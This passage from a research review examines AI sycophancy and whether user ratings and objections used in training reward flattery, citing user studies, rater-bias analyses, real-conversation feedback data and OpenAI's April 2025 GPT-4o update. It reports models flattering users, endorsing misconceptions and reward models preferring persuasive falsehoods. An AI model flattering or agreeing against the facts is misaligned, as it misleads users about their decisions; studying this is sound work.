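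The ratings in the table come from the policy discussions, which had no agreed right answer, so an assistant that argues against a four-day week isn't correcting a mistake. No participant saw the TruthfulQA answers, so the table doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this limit and also say that they did not vary tone separately from agreement.

In their other tests, which used a set of personal questions, the accuracy-first persona validated the user in 50% of its answers, compared with 78% for the default. It avoided direct disagreement in 54%, compared with 81%. So participants who talked to this persona probably got less reassurance and plainer language as well as more disagreement.

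Participants' ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ detectably between the default and either sycophantic persona. The default was already quite sycophantic, so more sycophancy may have done little to raise ratings. With only about 50 people per persona, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably either, after Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first drafts. The emails, about the wrong headphones and a noisy neighbour, were easy to write, so better feedback could do little to improve them. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinion about equally often with every persona, but their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona, compared with 3.6% with the default. Losing confidence is unpleasant, but it can be the right response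 to a good argument.

### Affirmation compared with neutrality

The experiments described so far compared an agreeing AI with a critical one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version of GPT-4o, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. The model then removed any remaining validating language in a second pass.

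In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then talked for three turns each with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging version of an AI, unlabelled and in random order. Afterwards, 54.6% said they most wanted to continue with the affirming version, well above the 33% expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but about as likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

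A separate experiment found a similar split. Its 391 participants discussed a personal situation with either the affirming or the neutral version and then rated the support they had received. The affirming version scored higher on recognising their strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations), on care and understanding (0.54), and on leaving them certain of what to do (0.39). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

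The neutral version criticised nobody, so its users had little to defend themselves against, yet they still rated it lower for emotional support. At least part of the preference for affirmation therefore seems to come from enjoying support rather than resisting a threat. A developer who filters out defensive pushback by looking for objections may miss this preference, because a user who merely enjoys one answer more than another may never object. The preference would still enter the training data as a higher rating or a choice between two answers.

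Users' approval was also a weak indicator of how they fared. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which those who used an AI discussed personal dilemmas with the same version throughout. Users of the affirming version consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral version did. By the end, however, the affirming version's users showed no detectable gain in intellectual humility or in feeling understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

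### Separating disagreement from tone

Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their versions the same instructions on tone, but removing every validating phrase still tends to make an answer colder. A cleaner test varies tone and agreement independently, so some users receive warm disagreement and others cool agreement.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, which had 804 participants, Cheng and colleagues rewrote each affirming and disapproving answer in the voice of a close friend, keeping the content the same. The warmer style had no detectable effect on ratings of quality, but it did affect moral trust, meaning belief in the model's integrity. Going by the reported coefficients, affirming answers scored about 0.6 points higher on moral trust than disapproving ones in the machine-like style, and this gap almost disappeared in the warm style. A kind tone may therefore persuade users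 that a critic means well, but not that the criticism is good.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The model either adopted the user's view or kept presenting both sides, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. Sun and Wang measured psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to think or act as they like. Their questions included how irritated participants felt and whether they had caught themselves looking for flaws in the answers. Reactance averaged 2.75 with the model that presented both sides and 2.09 with the one that adopted the user's view. It did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the complimentary and neutral models.

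That result doesn't rule out tone as a cause, even though it seems to point to disagreement, because participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They scored the complimentary version 4.97 out of 7 for warmth, friendliness and similar qualities, and the neutral version 4.81, so the experiment didn't test how people react to an AI that comes across as blunt.

Stronger evidence comes from Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with a GPT-5 model. The researchers told the model which side to argue, regardless of the participant's view, and whether to sound extroverted or introverted. The same instructions therefore led it to agree with some participants and disagree with others. Those who agreed with the model found it more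 competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying. Participants found the extroverted version clearly warmer than the introverted one, by 0.39 points out of 5, but its lead in satisfaction was not statistically significant.

The instructions on manner were the same, so tone probably does not explain why users who agreed with the model were more satisfied than those who disagreed. The difference was modest, with satisfaction about 0.16 standard deviations higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in agreement. It does not necessarily reflect defensiveness, since people can have good reasons to doubt a model that argues against a view they have thought through.

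Participants rated a model that disagreed with them as less persuasive than one that agreed, but their views moved further towards the position of the model that disagreed. Eder and colleagues suggest that AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, because people who give strong answers to a first questionnaire tend to give milder ones to a second. If the effect is real, users can give low ratings to responses they have learned from.

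### Measuring the threat itself

The experiments so far mostly measured trust, satisfaction or irritation. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked about self-threat directly. One of their five questions was whether participants agreed that "this helper makes me question my competence". In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers imagined preparing a client presentation. A colleague or ChatGPT offered help, either at the worker's request or unprompted.

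| Source of help | Average self-threat | Average willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, on request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, on request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Workers found help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, whether it came from a colleague or ChatGPT. The increase was about 0.8 standard deviations for a colleague but only 0.24 for ChatGPT, mainly because help from ChatGPT was already fairly threatening when workers had asked for it. Harari and Amir suggest that a colleague's help is easier to accept because people expect to return the favour, and that this doesn't apply to help from an AI.

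A second experiment, with 571 workers, used an imaginary assistant built into PowerPoint. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when workers had requested help, 2.93 when the assistant offered it unasked, and 2.84 when it drafted the slides without waiting for permission, with no detectable difference between the last two.

Workers' willingness to accept the help was 0.47 points lower for each extra point of self-threat they felt. An unrequested offer raised self-threat by 0.46 points, so on these figures threat accounts for about 0.22 points, or just under half, of the 0.50-point fall in willingness. This estimate is uncertain because participants answered all the questions after reading the scenario, and someone who already disliked the assistant might have agreed more readily that it made them feel incompetent.

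In these scenarios, an offer of help raised self-threat a little even though no one had made a mistake or been criticized. This widens the range of answers that could provoke defensive pushback. An assistant that rewrites a whole cover letter when the user asked about one sentence might have a similar effect, but that user would also have a legitimate complaint, since they didn't ask for a rewrite. Harari and Amir accept that unrequested help can take away people's sense of control as well as threaten their self-view. They tested only imagined situations and did not ask participants to judge whether an answer was sound.

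### When users mark down agreement

Users don't always reward an AI for agreeing with them. The largest study to find this is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), with 1,510 participants. Each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as dividing savings between investments, working out a tax bill, or choosing how much money to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then discussed some of the decisions with a chatbot before making them. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or extra ones to make the user feel confident in that leaning.

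Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though the evidence for that is weak (*p* < 0.10). The researchers carried out the stated choice about using it again for a random 1% of participants, so the answers had consequences. The ordinary version was itself sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The result is therefore consistent with Naveed and Fain's finding that openly flattering personas did no better than the default. Users may like some agreement without wanting more than current models give.

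Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on problems with a correct answer, even though it leaned towards their first idea. They looked for signs that flattery helps people accept criticism and found none.

In an experiment by Sun and Wang, users rated a complimentary model as less authentic when it adopted their opinion (3.55 out of 7) than when it kept presenting both sides (4.03). *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports that users also trusted a model less when it was sycophantic about factual questions. In that experiment with 100 people, those whose model misstated the facts to match their beliefs relied on it only 58% of the time. Their stated trust fell during the task, while it rose in the comparison group.

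In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who had often met disagreement from an AI adviser were no less likely to accept its later advice than experts who had seldom met it. One analysis even linked more disagreement to more acceptance. The study didn't randomly assign the number of disagreements, so it shows only that the expected resistance to later advice did not appear.

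Users rewarded affirmation most clearly when they were discussing their own conflicts and worries, and penalised it in tasks with money at stake or facts to get right. People may want different things in the two settings, or they may notice bad advice about a tax bill more easily than bad advice about a friendship. If either is true, ratings of factual answers should be safer to train on than ratings of personal advice. However, the experiments also used different models, instructions and questions, and none compared the two settings directly.

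### A design that would separate the causes

To isolate defensiveness, an experiment needs to use answers whose correctness is known and vary tone and relevance to the self independently. Suppose participants solve short reasoning problems, and an AI then disputes one of their answers, which is wrong in half the cases and right in the rest. For each problem, the AI always proposes the same alternative and gives the same reason, but it words the disagreement either bluntly ("This is wrong") or kindly ("You're close, but one step needs another look").

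Before participants see the correction, the researchers tell half of them that the problems measure intelligence, and the other half that they are helping to test a website. Everyone has already answered by then, so the two groups should be equally able and equally confident in their answers. If the intelligence group objects more, it can't be because its members had better reason to be confident.

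They could still come from more careful checking, because people who think their intelligence is at stake may look harder for mistakes. Researchers can tell the difference by including wrong corrections. The percentages below are invented, and the last column assumes the AI is right half the time.

| What participants believe, and how they react | Object to a sound correction | Object to a wrong correction | Share of objections that are valid |
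|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a website | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| Intelligence test, and they check more carefully | 5% | 65% | 93% |
| Intelligence test, and they become defensive | 25% | 60% | 71% |

Objections to wrong corrections rise in both intelligence groups, so they don't distinguish careful checking from defensiveness. Objections to sound corrections do, because careful checking lowers them and defensiveness raises them. If blunt wording adds as many objections in the website group as in the intelligence group, people probably just dislike rudeness. If it adds objections mainly in the intelligence group, bluntness is probably making the threat worse.

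Researchers could use the questions from Harari and Amir to confirm that the intelligence group felt more threatened. To check that the kind wording changed only the tone, they could use *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. In a test of the scale, chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic scored 2.17 standard deviations higher than others on agreement and 1.85 higher on obsequiousness. Simply making a chatbot more sycophantic would therefore confound tone with agreement, which this design has to avoid.

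Two kinds of wording, two descriptions of the task, and sound or wrong corrections make eight conditions. About 100 people in each would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in objections from 10% to 25%. The total would be about 800 participants, as many as Cheng and colleagues had in their live chat. Companies already collect many judgments from detached raters hired to compare answers.

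## Studies of the people hired to compare AI answers

Developers who hire raters to compare answers to other people's requests often give them guidelines and can include questions with known answers to catch careless raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a platform can't run such checks on ordinary users because it doesn't choose their questions and can't make them answer twice. The paper instead proposes inferring each user's attentiveness from their choices, but this may not identify defensive pushback, because a defensive user may be paying close attention.

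Suppose a rater compares two replies to the founder of the meal-delivery business, one explaining the 15-dollar loss and one praising the plan. The business isn't the rater's, so they have no self-image to protect by preferring the praise. They may prefer it anyway if they don't check the arithmetic, or if they think a good assistant should be encouraging.

### Whether raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features:

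$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in a reward model.

A single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by up to about six percentage points, from 50% to 56% (a weight of about 0.24). Two features of that size would raise it to 62%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

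Some of this effect may come from answers that did what the user asked, so it doesn't prove that the crowdworkers rewarded flattery. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a request for a vegetarian recipe states a preference.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a more direct test with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that bulls hate the colour red. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and another that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction was a single line such as "I don't think that's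 right", the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

The crowdworkers were not the users who supposedly held these beliefs, so defensiveness is unlikely to explain their mistakes. They probably couldn't tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. Each answer that agreed with the user was the best of 4,096 attempts by a model told to deceive, so everyday flattery would probably fool fewer people. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the claim that processed food has made human diets worse, so a few judgments counted as mistakes may not have been wrong.

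Later work found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In tests, its grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

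| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Real users of an open website | Annotators from five countries |
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |
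| Unsupported claims about oneself | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

When ties are excluded, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is appropriate, since an assistant should agree with a valid claim.

The differences between the datasets suggest that having a personal stake may affect how much people prefer agreement. When users were wrong on a moral or interpersonal question, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while crowdworkers playing the user favoured it by only 3. When the stakes were higher, real users preferred agreement more strongly, while crowdworkers preferred it less.

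However, the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, and some Chatbot Arena voters may be testing models with claims they don't believe. The results for particular kinds of claim could be based on little more than 100 pairs each, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Users' claims about themselves are the most relevant to self-threat, but only Community Alignment had enough of them to analyse. Its annotators preferred the less agreeable answer to these claims.

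### What sways raters, and why they disagree

Raters who can't easily check an answer may go by how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group gave each of 900 texts an overall score, and another marked the errors in each. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

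In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. A polite correction is often cautious ("you may want to check whether 25 dollars covers your advertising"), so even a rater with no stake in the plan could prefer a confident endorsement.

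Expertise doesn't remove these biases. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues studied reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In one experiment, 458 researchers who had not handled the papers rated either an original review or a version padded with repetition. The padding raised the average length from 268 words to 755. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7, and the originals scored 3.73.

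Raters also disagree with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs and four raters for each, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each, the figure was 24%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

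Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and found ten causes of disagreement. A single pair could have several.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
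| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is present, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

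Most of these disagreements come from taste or from unclear requests. None of the ten causes is a rater's hurt pride. That makes sense because the raters were judging answers to other people's questions, but Zhang and colleagues could hardly have detected hurt pride from the texts.

Disagreement among raters can help a developer interpret a user's objection. If raters with no stake in the conversation are split over an answer's length, a user who dislikes it probably has a different taste. Scores from ordinary reward models hide such splits. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, one existing reward model gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning, and that figure was still 76% where most raters had called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which made them better at telling disputed pairs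 from agreed ones.

### People who rate their own conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, rate AI answers to their own questions. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and in some conversations they encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects.

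Beforehand, participants had given factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. But these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may partly explain this. Participants gave lower scores to refusals and to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Together with features such as length and formatting, these explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

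PRISM can't show how many low scores were defensive, because many of its questions have no right answer and outsiders didn't rate the same AI responses. The conversations are public, though, so researchers could hire raters to score those responses and compare their scores with the participants'.

More recent projects have different aims. Community Alignment samples annotators from several countries to study differences in values. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM's ratings to study how to fine-tune models for individual people. If someone's ratings are defensive, a model fine-tuned on them could learn to avoid criticizing that person.

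### Comparing the user's verdict with a rater's

When a user and a detached rater judge the same answer differently, the difference must come from the people judging it. The cause could be the user's stake, a difference in taste, or something the user knows that the rater doesn't, such as a new contract that doubles what each customer pays.

The closest study comes from peer review, where a paper's authors are in the user's position. Goldberg and colleagues looked for authors who had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They kept 418 pairs in which the reviews were similar in length and other people's average ratings of them were within one point. The authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on a seven-point scale and preferred it about 82% of the time, with ties counted as half.

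The authors also rated critical reviewers' understanding of the paper lower, by 1.12 points on a five-point scale. People other than the authors showed no strong tendency to rate favourable reviews higher. The ratings did not affect whether a paper was accepted, so the authors had nothing practical to gain.

That is good evidence that people rate criticism lower when it is aimed at them, but some of the gap may not be defensive. Authors know their papers better than other readers do and may notice misreadings that others miss. If critical reviews contain more misreadings, some of the low ratings are genuine corrections. Authors could also give lower ratings because they are disappointed at losing a publication, without feeling any threat to their self-view.

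When little is at stake, the person who asked can be the better judge. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 searches that paid assessors had made for their own purposes. For each search in samples of these, they created two lists of results, one better on average. In one experiment, most of the better list came from Google's results ranked 12 to 20, and most of the worse list from those ranked 42 to 50. In all five experiments of this kind, people chose the better list more reliably for their own searches than strangers did.

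These results are compatible with the peer-review study. A search about a credit card's warranty threatens hardly anyone's self-image, so the benefit of the searcher's extra knowledge outweighs any defensiveness.

Outsiders can misjudge whether a user was satisfied, especially when they disagree with each other. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, studied 1,131 conversations in which a person played the assistant. Three outsiders rated each conversation while trying to see it from the user's side, and the researchers then reduced the ratings to satisfied or not. When all three outsiders agreed, their rating matched the user's 91% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was wrong about the user in 36% of those conversations.

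*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), a study of Amazon's Alexa with eight users, suggests that context matters more as a conversation goes on. Outsiders' ratings of single responses correlated at 0.76 with users' own ratings. When both groups rated the conversation so far, the correlation was only 0.36.

Hiring raters to label messages as defensive is unlikely to work well. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in their own posts, then other people and language models labelled the same posts. Agreement between the writers' labels and the others', measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. Defensiveness may be even harder to label, because users may not recognise it in themselves.

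Comparisons also have to allow for people's inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose that each choice matches the person's settled preference with probability $p$, independently of the other choice. Then

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.68,$$

which gives $p=0.8$. Two people with identical preferences who were this inconsistent would disagree on about a third of pairs, even if neither had a stake in the answer.

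No published study seems to have asked both users and uninvolved raters to judge the same AI answers when those answers threatened how the users saw themselves. Cheng and colleagues had some participants judge imagined disputes and others discuss their own, but the two groups saw different answers.

A good study would also include outsiders who know the user's private facts. Suppose users reject 40 of 100 critical answers, ordinary raters reject 15, and raters who have read a briefing on the user's situation reject 25. Missing knowledge would account for 10 points of the 25-point gap between users and ordinary raters. The other 15 points would come from the user's stake, their tastes and anything the briefing left out. Repeating the comparison with answers that don't criticise the user would help show how much of those 15 points comes from taste.

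### Changing when people give their verdict

Developers could also reduce the influence of the user's stake by changing when they ask for a rating. In peer review, *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes that authors rate the positive parts of a review, and the parts that show how well the reviewer understood the paper, before they see the criticism and the scores. This would prevent them from using the rating to punish the reviewer for either.

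An assistant could similarly summarise the founder's plan and ask whether the summary is right before judging the plan. If the founder confirms that advertising costs 40 dollars per customer and each customer brings in 25, a later complaint that the assistant misread the figures is less credible. If the assistant has misread 52 as 25, the founder can correct it before hearing any criticism that might make them defensive.

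Hindsight feedback delays the rating instead. Users normally rate advice as soon as they read it, before they can tell whether it will work. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show evaluators a simulation of what happens after someone follows the advice, and only then ask them to rate it. In the founder's case, the simulation might show the business signing up 1,000 customers and losing 15,000 dollars. The praise would then look much worse and the warning much better.

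Liang and colleagues tested the method on three advice tasks in simulation and ran experiments with people. Training on hindsight ratings made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers also found some evidence that the benefits carried over to other tasks. These results suggest that what pleases users immediately can differ from what helps them, and that training can make advice more helpful without making users much less satisfied.

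The results don't show whether hindsight reduces defensiveness, because immediate ratings can also be wrong when users lack information. A founder who has lost money may still blame the market, since people readily attribute failure to circumstances. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so a sound warning can look mistaken if the business succeeds.

The simulation can be wrong, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences are harder to simulate. If the simulation repeats the assistant's mistake of reading 52 dollars as 25, it will show a loss and seem to confirm a mistaken warning. Real outcomes avoid this problem, and users sometimes report them in the same conversation, for example when they run an assistant's code and paste the error message.

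## Evidence from real conversations and deployed assistants

Public collections of conversations contain hundreds of thousands of objections from people using an assistant for their own purposes. Two supply most of the evidence. WildChat comes from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people mainly try out and compare models, so its requests are shorter and often less well defined.

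### Five kinds of reaction

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into five types, four negative and one positive. One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept 223 after removing any that were offensive or not in English. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all. The last column of the table gives an invented defensive version of each type, from the founder of the meal-delivery business.

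| Type | Typical wording | Instances | Defensive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | "Review the plan again, as an investor who likes bold ideas." |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 | "No, advertising is an investment, so it doesn't count as a cost." |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 | "You're wrong, the plan is sound." |
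| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | "Are you sure you understand this industry?" |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 | "Thank you!", once the assistant has dropped its warning |

Defensive pushback could take any of these forms. It is hardest to rule out when the user says an answer is wrong without correcting it, because there is nothing to check. *From Retrieval to Synthesis (2026)* gives examples from students using ChatGPT, such as "ur wrong" and "thats not right". Another student gave a reason, writing "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong".

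Rephrasing carries a different risk, because it doesn't look like an objection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest turning it into a preference pair, assuming the second answer is better than the first. That is reasonable when a user clarifies an unclear request. But if the founder keeps rewording the request until the assistant praises the plan, the pair would train the model to prefer praise to a correct warning.

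Reading a million conversations by hand is impractical, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral, find and sort the feedback. On the conversations they had already read, it found 58% of the feedback, and 58 of the 134 passages it flagged (43%) were real feedback. In this test it never used the label for users pointing out an error without correcting it, which suggests that it misses or mislabels a lot of bare pushback. It did use that label on the whole collection, but as one of the two rarest.

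### Objections when the assistant disagrees

Finding out whether users object more when an assistant is wrong requires judging both its answers and their reactions. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, did this for about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Language models judged whether the assistant was right and whether the user's next message pushed back. Pushback included expressing doubt and insisting on the original position. The table shows what share of the users who replied pushed back.

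| | Assistant judged right | Assistant judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Assistant endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Disagreement raised pushback by about 12 points, and error raised it by about 5. But the effect of error depends heavily on which model judges. A second model judged 150 of the challenges. Users had pushed back on 14% of those it considered right and 27% of those it considered wrong.

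Huang's overall figures imply that roughly a quarter of the challenges were wrong. On that assumption, 29% of the pushback after a challenge was valid by the first model's rates, and 39% by the second's. In both cases, most of the pushback was against challenges that the judging model had rated as correct.

Pushback against a correct challenge isn't necessarily defensive, because people usually believe the positions they state and can sincerely dispute the challenge. One user in Huang's data argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, a belief with little obvious connection to the user's self-worth. Huang also didn't assign challenges and endorsements at random, and selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of users pushed back.

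Huang also had language models play the user in the same conversations. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back on 21% of correct challenges and 49% of wrong ones, so errors affected its pushback much more than they affected real users' pushback. If a quarter of challenges are wrong, about 44% of its pushback is valid. A developer who tests a training method only on such simulated users could therefore trust real objections too much. Two Claude models responded to disagreement much as real users did, but they pushed back far more often.

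### Does negative feedback mean a bad answer?

Liu and colleagues studied feedback in both collections, first labelling every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations with the same five types or as no feedback. More than half of users' messages later in these conversations were feedback, and most of it was negative. But the LMSYS conversations were chosen from those already known to contain feedback, so these rates are higher than in ordinary use.

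GPT-4o-mini labeled the larger samples, using a new prompt that included worked examples. When it labeled every message in a conversation, 61% of the messages it flagged were real feedback. It found 36% of all the feedback, compared with 27% for the earlier prompt.

Liu and colleagues conclude that most negative feedback results from an unsatisfying answer. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other causes, so they give no exact share. Refusals were too rare to explain much of the feedback. In WildChat, the requests that led to negative feedback were no more toxic and no worse written than random ones. In LMSYS, they were slightly more toxic and slightly worse written.

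This leaves several causes on the user's side, such as misreading an answer, changing their mind or feeling threatened. An unsatisfying answer can also be correct. The founder found the warning about the 15-dollar loss unsatisfying, so they would count towards the majority that Liu and colleagues describe.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether negative feedback helps with training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, seeing either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of each kind. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to random requests, and on the original conversations using a method that encourages praised answers and discourages criticised ones. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people,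 and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests taken from WildChat. The scores below are for models trained on WildChat data, and higher is better.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
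| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Answers that addressed the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but did worse on WildBench than new answers to random requests. With LMSYS data, they again did worse on WildBench for both models and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Mistral improved greatly with every set of new answers, largely because a stronger model had written them.

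Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. In a separate comparison, a reward model given only the original WildChat request scored the answer addressing the complaint higher than the other new answer 9% of the time. The figure rose to 44% when the model was also given the complaint. This fits their explanation, because it suggests that many complaints asked for something the original request had not. Errors in detecting feedback probably hurt the results too, but we can't tell from the experiment whether defensive pushback did.

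Don-Yehiya and colleagues had reported more encouraging results, but training on random conversations produced most of the same gain. After training on about 8,000 answers that users had praised, Mistral-7B beat the version without this training in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. After training on the same number of random conversations, it won 75%. Adding answers that users had called wrong raised the 78% to 79%.

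### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, which gave users' clicks a larger role in training. The update combined a reward signal based on those clicks with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the click signal 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.06 points. If the weights shift to 70% and 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.01 points, so training favours flattery even though neither signal's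 scores have changed.

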